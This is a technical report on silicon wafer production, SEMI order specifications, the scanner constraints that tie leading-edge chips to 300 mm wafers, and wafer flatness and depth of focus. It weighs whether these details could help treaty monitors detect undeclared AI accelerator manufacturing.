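# Silicon wafer specifications for leading-edge logic, memory and legacy chips, and their use in detecting undeclared AI chip production

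## Silicon wafers and the question for treaty monitors

A silicon wafer is a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon, and nearly every computer chip starts as a small patch of one. Specialist companies make the wafers and sell them to chipmakers, who order them to written specifications for size, flatness, purity and other properties. These specifications vary with the chip, so a controller for a car window and a processor for a data centre start on slightly different wafers.

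That variation might be useful to people outside the industry. If governments agreed to declare or cap their production of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, monitors would have to check that no factory was making them in secret. A chip factory cannot run without wafers, so monitors could look at wafer orders, and some treaty proposals do mention chipmaking inputs. Whether they would learn anything from the orders depends on details of the specifications, most of which buyers and sellers keep confidential.

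### From crystal to chip

Wafer production begins with quartz sand, which an arc furnace turns into silicon about 98% pure. Most of this silicon goes into steelmaking. *Silicon Wafer Production*, an explainer by the equipment maker MKS, puts the share used in electronics at 5 to 10%. Refiners turn that share into a gas, distil it until its main impurities fall to a few parts per billion, and deposit solid silicon from it. The resulting silicon is extremely pure but consists of many small, jumbled crystals.

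A wafer has to come from a single crystal. In the Czochralski process, the usual method, the wafer maker melts silicon in a quartz crucible and adds a trace of dopant, an element such as boron or phosphorus that sets how the silicon conducts. A machine dips a seed crystal about 5 mm across into the melt and draws it upward at a few centimetres an hour while a large cylinder of crystal grows beneath it. The cylinder picks up oxygen from the crucible, typically about 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, or 20 parts per million. A second method, float zone, avoids most of the oxygen by melting a silicon rod without a crucible. Siltronic, a German wafer maker, recommends this method for power devices.

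According to Siltronic, the wafer maker grinds the silicon cylinder to its final diameter, cuts a notch to mark the crystal's orientation, and pushes it through a web of fine wire that slices it into hundreds of wafers at once. Machines then round the brittle edges, and a laser marks each wafer with its supplier, some technical information and an individual number. Lapping between two rotating plates takes roughly ten micrometres off each face, etching removes the damage from sawing and lapping, and polishing gives the wafer a mirror finish. Makers usually polish wafers of 200 mm or less on one side and 300 mm wafers on both.

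Many customers buy the polished wafer as it is. For others, the maker adds a step called epitaxy, in which it heats the wafer and passes a silicon-bearing gas over it so that a thin new layer of crystal grows on top. The result is an epitaxial wafer. GlobalWafers' *Wafer Solutions*, a wafer maker's catalogue, gives two reasons to pay for the layer. It can have different electrical properties from the silicon below, which helps isolate neighbouring circuit elements, and it is nearly free of surface imperfections. The catalogue also notes that makers of power devices have traditionally used epitaxial wafers, so an order for them does not by itself point to an advanced chip.

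The chip factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For most layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film (lithography), and then etches or dopes the areas that the pattern leaves open. After many rounds, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A brochure from the Japanese wafer maker SUMCO shows the remaining steps as dicing, assembly and packaging, in that order. A saw cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, and an assembly plant mounts one or more dies in a package that connects them to other components. Factories also buy test wafers, which they use to check their machines and do not turn into chips. GlobalWafers sells these to generally looser specifications.

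### Logic, memory and legacy chips

Logic chips perform computations. Leading-edge logic here means processors made with the newest manufacturing processes, which chipmakers sell as "7 nm" or smaller. These names once referred to a physical dimension on the chip, but they are now best read as labels for generations.

Memory chips store data. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power and is used in storage drives. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack several DRAM dies, usually on top of a base die. The stack sits right beside the processor so that data travels only a short distance.

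Legacy chips are made with older processes, defined here as 28 nm and above, on 200 mm or 300 mm wafers. SEMI (2026), the trade association for the chip supply chain, lists cars, industrial machines and consumer electronics as their typical uses. Processes between 7 nm and 28 nm fall into neither group, and this report discusses them later as a source of innocent wafer orders.

An AI accelerator combines logic and memory in one package. One example is NVIDIA's Rubin, which the company describes as ramping into full production. It has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and up to 288 GB of HBM in stacks twelve dies high. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each compute die at around 800 mm² and the process at 3 nm. Micron (2026) ships a 36 GB, twelve-die stack for the same platform. Eight of these stacks make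 up 288 GB, which matches the eight memory sites in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. One accelerator therefore contains two logic dies and 96 DRAM dies, plus eight base dies if each stack has one.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². It holds roughly 65 dies of 800 mm², excluding the incomplete dies at its round edge. That is enough for about 32 two-die accelerators if every die works, but in practice some do not.

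An accelerator uses two types of wafer. In its review of 2025, SEMI credited AI with strong demand for "advanced epitaxial wafers in logic and polished wafers" for HBM. But according to BoreCraft's blog post *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*, Micron is handing the base die of a coming HBM generation to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, with some versions on processes as advanced as 3 nm. An HBM stack with such a base die would also use leading-edge logic wafers. NAND flash is not in the accelerator package; Micron sells it for AI data centres in separate drives.

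A monitor can learn more from orders for logic wafers than from orders for DRAM wafers. A secret producer might buy finished HBM stacks from another supplier and make only the logic dies, so its orders would include no DRAM wafers. Avoiding logic wafer purchases is harder. The producer would have to get finished logic dies elsewhere, and then some other factory must have bought the wafers.

### What a wafer order specifies

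In the early 1970s, each chip production line had its own preferred wafer shape, so suppliers had to keep large stocks of wafers that were similar but not interchangeable. When silicon ran short, suppliers proposed a short list of diameters and thicknesses, which SEMI turned into formal specifications in 1973, according to Bullis (1993) in *Evolution of Silicon Materials Characterization*, a history written for the US standards institute NIST. The suppliers deliberately left out electrical and crystal properties because these varied widely and were generally specific to one manufacturing process. Bullis regards the decision to standardize geometry but leave material properties flexible as a key reason the standards succeeded.

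SEMI, the industry's standards body, has separate specifications for polished and epitaxial wafers. Its *Specification for Polished Single Crystal Silicon Wafers* (2018), or M1, sets the standard dimensions and lists what an order should contain, both for polished wafers and for the wafers underneath epitaxial layers. SEMI's *Specification for Silicon Epitaxial Wafers* (2017), or M62, covers the epitaxial layer itself. SEMI's *Format for Silicon Wafer Specification Form for Order Entry* covers the order form, and China has a national standard for the same purpose, *Specification for order entry format of silicon wafers* (2015). Buyer and supplier use these documents as a template and agree on the actual limits between themselves. A wafer's grade is the full set of limits to which the supplier sells it.

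The table lists the main items. Its last column follows the 1993 edition of the form, which Bullis reprints in full. Later editions may differ on some items.

| Parameter | Plain meaning | Did SEMI offer a standard value in 1993? |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter and thickness | Size of the disc | Yes |
| Bow and warp | How far the whole disc bends | Yes |
| Growth method and crystal orientation | How the crystal grew, and which crystal plane forms the surface | No |
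| Dopant and resistivity | Which element sets the conduction, and how strongly the silicon resists current | No |
| Oxygen concentration | Oxygen that the crystal took up from the crucible | No |
| Site flatness | How level the surface is within a patch the size of one exposure | No |
| Nanotopography | Very shallow ripples, nanometres high and millimetres wide | Not on the form |
| Surface defects | Scratches, pits and particles | Yes, for visual inspection |
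| Metal contamination | Stray metal atoms such as iron or copper | No |
| Epitaxial layer thickness and resistivity | Depth of the added layer and how it conducts | No, only for how much they may vary |

A buyer must specify only the diameter, thickness, orientation, dopant, resistivity and a few other basics. Bullis points out that even for these, a buyer with no preference can enter something like "any". Flatness and oxygen content were optional, although they are among the properties one would expect to distinguish a leading-edge wafer from an ordinary one.

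SEMI publishes some guidance for advanced chips, but it does not extend to processes at 7 nm and below. M1 includes guides for 300 mm wafers at the 32, 22 and 16 nm generations and nothing smaller. M62 also has guides for advanced integrated circuits, but warns that they "are not formal specifications"; the limits a buyer needs depend on the device and the process. For 7 nm and below, the public standards name the parameters and describe how to measure them, but the values set in contracts are unknown.

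Old industry roadmaps fill part of the gap but need careful reading. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint planning document, listed the wafer properties that future chips were expected to need. Huff (2000), in *Silicon Wafers for the Mesoscopic Era*, explained that most of these values came from models and were only as reliable as the models. For example, the roadmap's model set the critical particle size at a third to a half of the smallest printed feature, yet suppliers reported that wafers for 180 nm chips apparently worked well with particles as large as the feature itself. Huff distinguished wafers that a chipmaker will tolerate from wafers that give the best performance and yield (the share of dies that work). A roadmap target is closer to the second than to a minimum requirement.

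A number on an order is also hard to interpret without its test method. To find the oxygen content of silicon, laboratories measure how much infrared light it absorbs and multiply by a conversion factor. Between 1964 and the early 1980s, standards bodies adopted several different factors, the largest nearly twice the smallest, so the same wafer could be reported as having quite different oxygen contents. An international experiment later established a common value. On the 1993 form, the buyer still states which factor applies and whether the supplier should test every wafer or only a sample. A monitor comparing orders from two suppliers would also need that information.

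### When a specification would count as a signature

The question for treaty monitors is whether any wafer specification, or combination of specifications, in an order would give them good reason to suspect undeclared production of AI accelerators. Such a specification or combination would have to be needed for AI accelerators, rare in other uses and visible to the monitors.

Producers may prefer a wafer specification without needing it. A producer that can make working accelerators on a lesser wafer, though with more faulty dies, may order that wafer to avoid detection. It might also substitute one type of wafer for another. For high yield in logic chips with very small features, the GlobalWafers catalogue lists several kinds of epitaxial wafer, a wafer baked in argon, and a polished wafer grown with almost no crystal defects. The catalogue does not tie them to 7 nm processes, so the list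 is only weak evidence that a producer could switch between these wafers.

A wafer order is stronger evidence of undeclared AI chip production when fewer other factories buy the same grade. If 21 factories buy a grade and one of them is secretly making accelerators, a monitor who knows only the grade and picks a buyer at random has a 1 in 21 chance of finding it. A widely used specification could not identify that factory, but if accelerators require the specification, monitors could rule out factories that don't buy it. Phone and PC processors are the obvious difficulty because they are made on the same processes as accelerators, and ordinary DRAM raises the same problem for HBM.

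The order form is a private commercial document, but its common vocabulary would make disclosure easier if an agreement required it. An inspector with an unused wafer could read its laser mark, which according to MKS gives details such as silicon type, resistivity and manufacturer. Neither MKS nor Siltronic mentions flatness or defect limits in the mark, so the inspector would probably have to measure the wafer or ask for the paperwork.

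The later sections test these three conditions, one group of specifications at a time, beginning with diameter.

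## Why immersion and EUV lithography need 300 mm wafers

Diameter is the easiest wafer specification to check, since an inspector needs only a ruler. Chipmakers have little choice but to produce leading-edge logic on 300 mm wafers, because the lithography machines that print such chips, called scanners, and the equipment around them are built for that size.

### What the scanners can print

A scanner projects a reduced image of a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest regular pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light it focuses on the wafer:

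half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

A dry scanner has air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps NA below 1. Immersion lithography replaces the air with water. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner market, lists dry machines with an NA of up to 0.93 and immersion machines with up to 1.35, close to the practical limit for water, in its *Annual Report 2012*. With 193 nm light, the formula gives a smallest half-pitch of 52 nm for dry machines and 36 nm for immersion machines. ASML rates its current dry models at 65 nm and its immersion models at 38 nm. EUV lithography uses 13.5 nm light, so even with an NA of 0.33 its theoretical limit is about 10 nm.

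The tightest wiring in a 7 nm process repeats roughly every 40 nm, which is a half-pitch of 20 nm. An EUV scanner can print these lines in one exposure, while an immersion scanner needs at least two.

### How the equipment fixes the diameter

Inside the scanner, a robotic wafer handler places each wafer on a wafer table, a very flat plate that grips it from below. The table rides on a motorised stage, which moves the wafer under the lens one exposure at a time. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. The handler's grip, the table and the programmed path of the stage all depend on where the wafer's edge is.

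The wafer's edge matters more in an immersion scanner, where a part called the immersion hood keeps a small pool of water under the lens as the wafer moves. When the scanner exposes a chip near the edge, the pool lies partly on the wafer and partly on the surface around it, so the two must be nearly level, with only a narrow gap between them. A 200 mm wafer centred on a table made for 300 mm wafers would leave a bare ring 50 mm wide. EUV scanners use no water. They work in a vacuum, where suction cannot hold a wafer, so the table grips it with an electric field.

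The machines used alongside the scanner are also built for particular wafer diameters. A track, which usually connects directly to the scanner, spins light-sensitive film onto the wafer, bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. ASML's *Albany NanoTech pioneers 193nm immersion lithography R&D* describes an early research programme in which an ASML scanner and a Tokyo Electron track formed a single 300 mm platform. Wafers travel between machines in sealed carriers, which typically have 25 slots of a fixed width. In etching and deposition chambers, the gas flow, heating and electrodes have to treat the wafer evenly out to its edge. A producer with a 200 mm immersion scanner would therefore still need a matching set of other advanced machines.

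No law of physics requires immersion or EUV scanners to use 300 mm wafers. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Immersion Microstepper XIS193* describes an immersion machine with a 200 mm stage for research and development. Scanner makers have also adapted production machines to smaller wafers when customers would pay. Doe's *New ASML 193nm tool* reported that ASML was offering a dry scanner, the XT:1250, to both 200 mm and 300 mm factories for delivery in 2004. To fit the scanner into older buildings, ASML cut its floor space by 25%, partly by moving one section outside the cleanroom, and reduced the amount of water and gas it needed.

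However, larger wafers are usually more economical. Nikon's *Lineup* lists a dry scanner, the NSR-S215D, that can process at least 330 wafers an hour at 200 mm, with 46 exposures on each, or 200 wafers an hour at 300 mm, with 96 exposures on each. That comes to about 15,200 exposures an hour at 200 mm and 19,200 at 300 mm, or about a quarter more on the larger wafers. A company developing a new advanced process therefore has little reason to ask for a 200 mm scanner.

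### Which scanners take 200 mm wafers

Few companies make immersion or EUV scanners. *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), states that ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners and accounts for 90% of immersion scanner shipments. The Japanese company Nikon also makes immersion scanners. The table lists the wafer sizes that ASML and Nikon publish for some of their current and recent models.

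| Scanner | Type | Published wafer size |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE:3400B, NXE:3600D | EUV | 300 mm |
| ASML NXT:1980Fi, NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i | Immersion | 300 mm |
| Nikon NSR-S625E, NSR-S636E | Immersion | 300 mm |
| ASML NXT:2100i, NXT:2150i; Nikon NSR-S635E | Immersion | None given |
| ASML XT:860N; Nikon NSR-S215D | Dry, 248 nm light | 200 mm and 300 mm |
| ASML XT:400M; Nikon NSR-SF155 | Dry, 365 nm light | 200 mm and 300 mm |

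ASML and Nikon both advertise 200 mm support where they offer it. ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, a catalogue of its non-EUV scanners, mentions 200 mm wafers only for dry machines. It says ASML introduced a 200 mm version of its XT scanners in 2016 because demand for car, industrial and connected-device chips was growing. Nikon's *NSR-S636E* lists 300 mm as the only wafer size for the company's newest immersion model. The immersion models with no published wafer size belong to the same product families as the 300 mm ones, so they almost certainly take 300 mm wafers too.

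The same goes for the latest EUV machines, called High-NA, which have a larger aperture. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, that standard EUV scanner shares its bottom module, including the wafer handler, with the High-NA platform. The standard platform exposes 300 mm wafers, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. Gerstl's *Imec Receives the World's Most Advanced High-NA EUV System* reports that the Belgian research institute imec has put its High-NA machine in a 300 mm cleanroom.

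Sources are less clear on whether older immersion scanners take only 300 mm wafers. ASML's *Annual Report 2009* (2010) lists three immersion models in the XT family, the XT:1700, XT:1900 and XT:1950. A note under the list, which covers both dry and immersion models, describes XT as a system "for 200 and 300 mm wafer sizes". Datasheet summaries in GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment*, however, describe the XT:1700Fi and XT:1900Gi as machines for 300 mm wafers, and the dry XT:1450G as a machine for both sizes.

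It is also unclear whether ASML's first commercial immersion scanner, the pre-production XT:1250i, could process 200 mm wafers. ASML (2003) announced it as the immersion version of the XT:1250, a dry scanner it was selling to 200 mm factories, but gave no wafer size. Nikon's *Products archive* lists the speed of three early immersion models for 300 mm wafers only, while it lists speeds for both sizes for several old dry models.

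ASML may have been able to supply an early immersion scanner for 200 mm wafers, but there is no clear example of a chipmaker using one in production. A monitor should probably treat 300 mm as a practical requirement with a small chance of exceptions. A government trying to evade an agreement could in principle rebuild an old XT scanner or design its own 200 mm scanner. It would then also have to rebuild or redesign much of the factory's other equipment, and it would gain little because many innocent factories also buy 300 mm wafers.

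### The 300 mm standard and the failed move to 450 mm

SEMI's M1 standard used to let the diameter of a 300 mm wafer vary by 0.2 mm either way. In July 2024 a SEMI committee voted to halve this to 0.1 mm, subject to a procedural review, according to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2024). An ASML representative presented the case for the change. A clear majority of the 24 responses to an earlier industry survey favoured it "mainly due to capability reasons", which probably means that wafer makers could already meet the tighter limit.

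The vote shows that equipment makers care about small differences in diameter. A 200 mm wafer misses the 300 mm standard by 100 mm, a thousand times the new tolerance. But the new limit doesn't help monitors tell which wafers are meant for AI chips, because M1 covers polished 300 mm wafers for every kind of chip. A supplier following the standard would apply the limit to wafers for car controllers as well as accelerators.

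Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300 mm ones. The change would have required new versions of nearly every machine in the factory, and ASML paused its work on 450 mm scanners in 2013. The industry never adopted the size, and by 2024 SEMI's Japanese committee had proposed deleting the 450 mm material from M1 and related standards. The most advanced factories therefore still use the same wafer size as factories built two decades ago. If the industry had switched, the newest factories might have used 450 mm wafers while older ones stayed at 300 mm, and a monitor could have learned much more from diameter alone.

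### What diameter rules out and what it leaves in

A factory equipped only for 200 mm wafers is very unlikely to be making an accelerator's logic dies or the DRAM for its HBM, so monitors can largely set aside a large and varied group of factories. imec uses its 200 mm cleanroom for optical circuits, tiny mechanical devices and chips that move fluids through narrow channels. Commercial 200 mm lines also make many of the world's power, analog and sensor chips. Monitors would need to know which factory receives each wafer, because a company may run both 200 mm and 300 mm factories.

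The remaining group is also large. It includes DRAM, even the ordinary kind in phones and PCs, and memory makers buy the same scanners as logic makers. ASML describes its TWINSCAN NXT:2050i immersion scanner as suited to 300 mm wafers for both advanced logic and DRAM. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the Korean memory maker SK hynix installed a High-NA EUV scanner at its DRAM factory in September 2025. NAND flash makers also use 300 mm wafers.

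Older logic chips of the 90 nm generation can be made on 200 mm or 300 mm wafers, because ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, which take wafers of up to 200 mm, can print features down to 90 nm. Finer processes, down to 28 nm, run mostly on 300 mm lines. These lines make large numbers of display drivers, wireless chips and car controllers, and they would order wafers of the same diameter as a secret accelerator factory.

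The number of 300 mm factories that don't make AI chips is also growing. Makers of image sensors and power devices, which long relied on 200 mm or smaller wafers, have been moving production to 300 mm. The German chipmaker Infineon already makes power devices on 300 mm wafers. Nikon offers its *NSR-S215D KrF lithography scanner* for image sensors, memory and older logic, on either 200 mm or 300 mm wafers. Once a factory moves to 300 mm, a monitor can no longer rule it out by wafer diameter.

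### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

An EUV scanner in a 300 mm factory would be a strong sign of advanced chip production, but the absence of one would not rule it out. Export controls prevent Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying EUV scanners, yet Fedasiuk and Torres report that it produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 using immersion scanners.

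SMIC relied on multi-patterning, which builds one layer of a chip from several coarser patterns. An immersion scanner with a half-pitch of 38 nm can print lines that repeat every 76 nm. In the simplest version, the chipmaker prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints a second set halfway between the first. The finished lines repeat every 38 nm, close to the spacing that the tightest wiring in a 7 nm process requires. In other versions, the chipmaker deposits material along the sides of the first lines and uses it as the finer pattern, which reduces the need to align a second exposure.

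The extra steps take time and reduce the share of chips that work. By Fedasiuk and Torres's count, a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. They estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They also cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of its chips may work. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because Fedasiuk and Torres are arguing for tighter export controls and the cost and yield figures are outside estimates, but the extra steps add time and reduce yield whatever the exact numbers are. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* noted that the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries had also planned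 its first 7 nm process without EUV.

Repeated exposures can replace EUV, but using them to replace immersion as well, so that 200 mm lines could make 7 nm chips, looks very difficult. A dry scanner rated at 65 nm prints lines that repeat every 130 nm, so reducing that spacing to 40 nm would take about four interleaved patterns, where immersion needs two. Each pattern must also align accurately with the one before. ASML quoted an alignment error of about 6 nm for its leading dry 193 nm scanners in 2009, nearly a third of the width of a 20 nm line. Nikon's newest immersion scanner keeps the error to 2.1 nm or less. Depositing material beside the lines would avoid some of these alignments, but the factory would still have to cut and connect the lines in the right places.

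Diameter cannot show whether a 300 mm wafer is meant for EUV or immersion production, because a factory with EUV uses it only for the most demanding layers and prints the rest of the same wafer with immersion and dry scanners. Knowing that a factory owns immersion scanners would not show whether it makes advanced chips either. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, chipmakers use that model for both advanced and mature processes, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing a scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production. If wafers for the two kinds of lithography differ at all, the difference must be in another specification, such as flatness, which matters because a scanner can keep only a thin range of heights in focus.

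## Wafer flatness and lithographic focus

Printed lines blur where a wafer's surface rises or dips out of the scanner's focus, and they may come out too wide, too narrow or broken. Chipmakers therefore put flatness limits in their wafer orders. If logic dies for AI accelerators needed flatter wafers than other chips, those limits could help a monitor find an undeclared factory.

### How wafer makers measure flatness

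The crudest measure of flatness is GBIR, the global backside ideal range, which is the difference in thickness between the thickest and thinnest points on the whole wafer. The name comes from the assumption that the back of the wafer is ideally flat, so any variation in thickness appears on the front.

GBIR is a poor guide to focus because a scanner exposes the wafer one small area at a time. For example, a wafer shaped like a perfect wedge, 300 nm thicker on one side than on the other, has a GBIR of 300 nm. But its surface slopes by only 1 nm per millimetre, and the scanner can tilt the wafer slightly to cancel the slope.

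SFQR, which measures flatness site by site, allows for this tilt. The measuring machine divides the front surface into rectangular sites, finds the plane that best fits each site, and subtracts it. SFQR is the range of the remaining heights. Suppose one end of a site is 60 nm higher than the other. Subtracting the plane removes the slope and leaves bumps and dips that reach 12 nm above the plane and 9 nm below it, so the site's SFQR is 21 nm. A buyer can limit the value for the worst site or state what share of the sites must pass. The sample specifications in *Ultra Flat Wafers*, a web page by the distributor Silicon Valley Microelectronics, require every site to pass.

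An SFQR value is hard to interpret without the site size. A larger site takes in more of the wafer's curvature, so the same wafer will generally have a higher SFQR on larger sites. Silicon Valley Microelectronics uses sites of 26 × 8 mm. A scanner prints an area up to 26 mm wide by sweeping a narrow strip of light along it, so a short site better matches the area the lens exposes at one moment. *Starting Materials and Functional Layers for The 2005 International Technology Roadmap* (Huff, Myers and colleagues, 2005) still treated 25 × 25 mm as the relevant size for the industry's targets.

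Rectangular sites fit badly around the edge of a round wafer. ESFQR, the edge version of SFQR, uses a ring of 72 sectors, each covering 5° and reaching 30 or 35 mm inward. As with SFQR, the machine fits a plane to each sector and measures the range of the surface's deviations from it. The outer 30 mm of a 300 mm wafer makes up 36% of its area, so a chipmaker could lose many dies to poor flatness there.

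The edge is also the hardest part to polish. In the Siltronic patent *Monocrystalline Semiconductor Wafer and Method for Producing a Semiconductor Wafer*, Roettger, Becker and colleagues (2021) explain that polishing fluid flows against the edge and that the soft polishing pad sinks under the wafer's weight and pressure. Both effects make the last few millimetres thinner than the rest, even when the maker gives the wafer a slightly hollow shape overall to compensate. The industry calls this thinning edge roll-off. SEMI has one standard method for measuring how far the surface drops and another, called ZDD, for measuring how sharply it curves.

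Wafer orders exclude the outermost ring, usually 1 or 2 mm wide, from the flatness limits. Narrowing the ring from 2 mm to 1 mm applies the limits to some of the steepest roll-off, so a 30 nm limit is much harder to meet with a 1 mm exclusion than with a 2 mm one.

Less roll-off can make a wafer more prone to handling defects. Hu, Lai and colleagues, in *Prediction of Wafer Handling-Induced Point Defects in 300 mm Silicon Wafer Manufacturing* (2023), examined 1,000 polished wafers from a Chinese supplier after a measuring machine had gripped them by the edge. The grippers left specks on the wafers whose surfaces curved away gently near the rim, but none on those that curved away most sharply, because there they touched only the bevel, outside the polished surface. ESFQR did not predict the specks.

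### How much height a lens can tolerate

The numerical aperture of a lens is NA = n sin θ, where θ is the angle between the axis and the edge of the lens's cone of light, and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap below the lens. The index is 1 for a vacuum, almost exactly 1 for air, and about 1.44 for water at a wavelength of 193 nm.

At perfect focus, all the light waves arrive in step. If the surface sits too low by a distance δ, light along the axis travels δ further, while light at the edge of the cone travels only δ cos θ further. The two fall out of step by nδ(1 − cos θ). A traditional rule accepts an error of a quarter of a wavelength, λ/4, so the surface can move by λ / [4n(1 − cos θ)] in either direction. Doubling this gives the total depth of focus. For a narrow cone, it simplifies to:

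depth of focus = k₂ × n × λ / NA²

The factor k₂ equals 1 under the quarter-wavelength rule. In a factory, it depends on the pattern, how the scanner illuminates the mask (the plate that carries the pattern), and how much line-width variation the chipmaker will accept. The table shows the depth of focus with k₂ set to 1. Its last column uses the full expression, which is more accurate for the wide cones of light in dry and immersion scanners.

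| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Simplified formula | Full expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 223 nm | 153 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 152 nm | 103 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 124 nm | 121 nm |
| EUV, High-NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 45 nm | 41 nm |

### What else uses up the focus

Only part of this depth is available for unevenness in the wafer. The light-sensitive film, or resist, takes up some of it, because the image must stay reasonably sharp from the top of the film to the bottom. More is lost because the lens doesn't focus every part of the image at exactly the same height, the wafer table, or chuck, is not perfectly flat, and the scanner makes small errors when it measures the surface and positions the wafer.

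A rough budget for a standard EUV scanner, with figures invented for illustration, shows how these errors combine. The budget starts at 124 nm, and the resist takes up 35 nm, which leaves 89 nm. The chuck contributes 25 nm of error, the lens 25 nm and the levelling system 30 nm. These errors are largely independent and will rarely all peak in the same place, so an engineer would add their squares and take the square root, which gives 46 nm. By the same rule, the wafer can use √(89² − 46²), or about 76 nm.

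The result is very sensitive to k₂. If k₂ is 0.8 instead of 1, the depth of focus falls from 124 nm to 99 nm, and the wafer's share drops from 76 nm to about 44 nm. To calculate a factory's flatness limit, a monitor would therefore need to know not only the wavelength and NA of the factory's scanners but also k₂ and the other errors, which depend on the factory's process and equipment.

Scanners correct many wafer errors before they affect focus. The chuck pulls the wafer flat, which removes most of the bow and warp. The scanner then maps the height of the surface and continually raises, lowers and tilts the wafer during the exposure to follow the map. This corrects wedges and other gradual changes in thickness. It cannot correct a bump or hollow smaller than the strip of light, because the whole strip must share one height and one tilt. The SFQR calculation roughly imitates the scanner's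 correction by subtracting a plane. Sharp roll-off at the edge is difficult to correct because the surface curves within the strip. A separate specification, nanotopography, covers ripples a few millimetres wide.

The chuck can also make the wafer less flat. Huff and colleagues described the interaction between the two as a three-dimensional problem that depends especially on how the chuck levels the wafer and supports it near the edge. Chucks also become less flat with use. Huff and colleagues considered it impractical for wafer suppliers to measure every wafer as it would sit on the customer's chuck, because factories use so many chuck designs. One widely used measuring machine avoids the chuck's influence by holding the wafer upright by its edge, according to Hu and colleagues. The flatness value on a wafer's paperwork thus describes the wafer alone, and the same wafer may print well in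 one factory and less well in another.

The back of the wafer also affects flatness, because a particle trapped between it and the chuck pushes up the silicon above. ITRS's *Front End Processes* (2011), a chapter of the industry roadmap, reported that chipmakers in an earlier survey did not consider this a significant cause of poor site flatness. But the contributors agreed that particles larger than about 50 µm would harm focus. They had no accepted model for how the shape of the wafer's back interacts with the chuck, so they set no target for that shape.

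Even a perfectly flat wafer becomes uneven during chip production. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor notes that most SEMI standards for wafer shape have dealt with the bare wafer, although its shape can change considerably later. Each film the factory deposits can bend the wafer, and each polishing step can leave some areas higher than others. By the time the factory prints the wiring, only part of the unevenness comes from the wafer supplier.

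### Whether EUV requires flatter wafers

Moving from immersion to standard EUV lithography changes the depth of focus little. The simplified formula gives EUV about 19% less depth than immersion, and the full expression gives it about 17% more. EUV resists are also usually thinner, so they take up less of the depth of focus.

The pattern being printed also affects the comparison, in both directions. An immersion scanner printing lines that repeat every 76 nm works at a k₁ of about 0.27, close to the theoretical limit of 0.25. An EUV scanner printing lines that repeat every 40 nm works at about 0.49, which leaves more room for error. However, the EUV lines are only about half as wide, so a blur that changes their width by 2 nm has proportionally about twice the effect. This second effect comes from the smaller features and would apply to any kind of lithography. A factory that makes 7 nm chips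 with immersion and multi-patterning also has to control the width of its final lines very tightly.

The roadmap's contributors reached a similar view before EUV entered mass production. Their 2011 chapter said that EUV could strongly affect the flatness requirement and that, depending on NA, the existing targets might be "sufficient, or possibly overstated". ITRS's *Front End Processes Summary* (2013) updated the table of wafer targets but not the chapter's text, so this remained the roadmap's published explanation. Although it was only a forecast, the optics support it for an NA of 0.33. A monitor could not use flatness to distinguish a 7 nm factory that has EUV from one that relies on immersion.

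High-NA EUV raises NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which cuts the depth of focus by nearly two thirds. In the hypothetical budget above, a 20 nm resist would leave 25 nm of depth, less than the 46 nm that the chuck, lens and levelling errors take up together. Even if the scanner maker halved all three errors, only about 9 nm would remain for the wafer.

Chen, in *High-NA Hard Sell*, puts the usable depth of focus for High-NA below 30 nm and calculates that a focus error of 15 nm noticeably degrades lines that repeat every 40 nm. The High-NA lens collects four beams of light from this pattern where the 0.33 NA lens collects two, and the extra beams go out of phase faster as the surface moves out of focus. Chen is a critic of the technology, and other patterns may tolerate larger errors. But the basic loss of depth follows from the formula, so High-NA is the best reason to expect a distinctly flatter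 grade of wafer.

Such a grade would still be a weak sign of AI chip production. SMIC's 7 nm process uses no EUV, so an AI accelerator does not need High-NA, and SK hynix has installed a High-NA scanner to make DRAM.

### Roadmap targets and what buyers ordered

For years the industry roadmap published a target for site flatness. The 2006 edition projected that the limit for 300 mm wafers would fall below 45 nm by 2010 and perhaps to 25 nm by 2015, according to *Manufacture and Metrology of 300 mm Silicon Wafers with Ultra-Low Thickness Variations* (Griesmann, Wang and colleagues, 2007).

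These numbers seem to come from a rule of thumb. A timeline that Huff and colleagues presented in 2005 labels the chip generations for 2010 and 2015 as 45 nm and 25 nm, the same as the flatness targets. The roadmap's targets therefore allowed the surface to deviate from flat by about the width of the chip's smallest features. But depth of focus depends on wavelength and NA, which stay the same for years and then change abruptly when chipmakers adopt a new kind of scanner, so it does not shrink in step with feature size.
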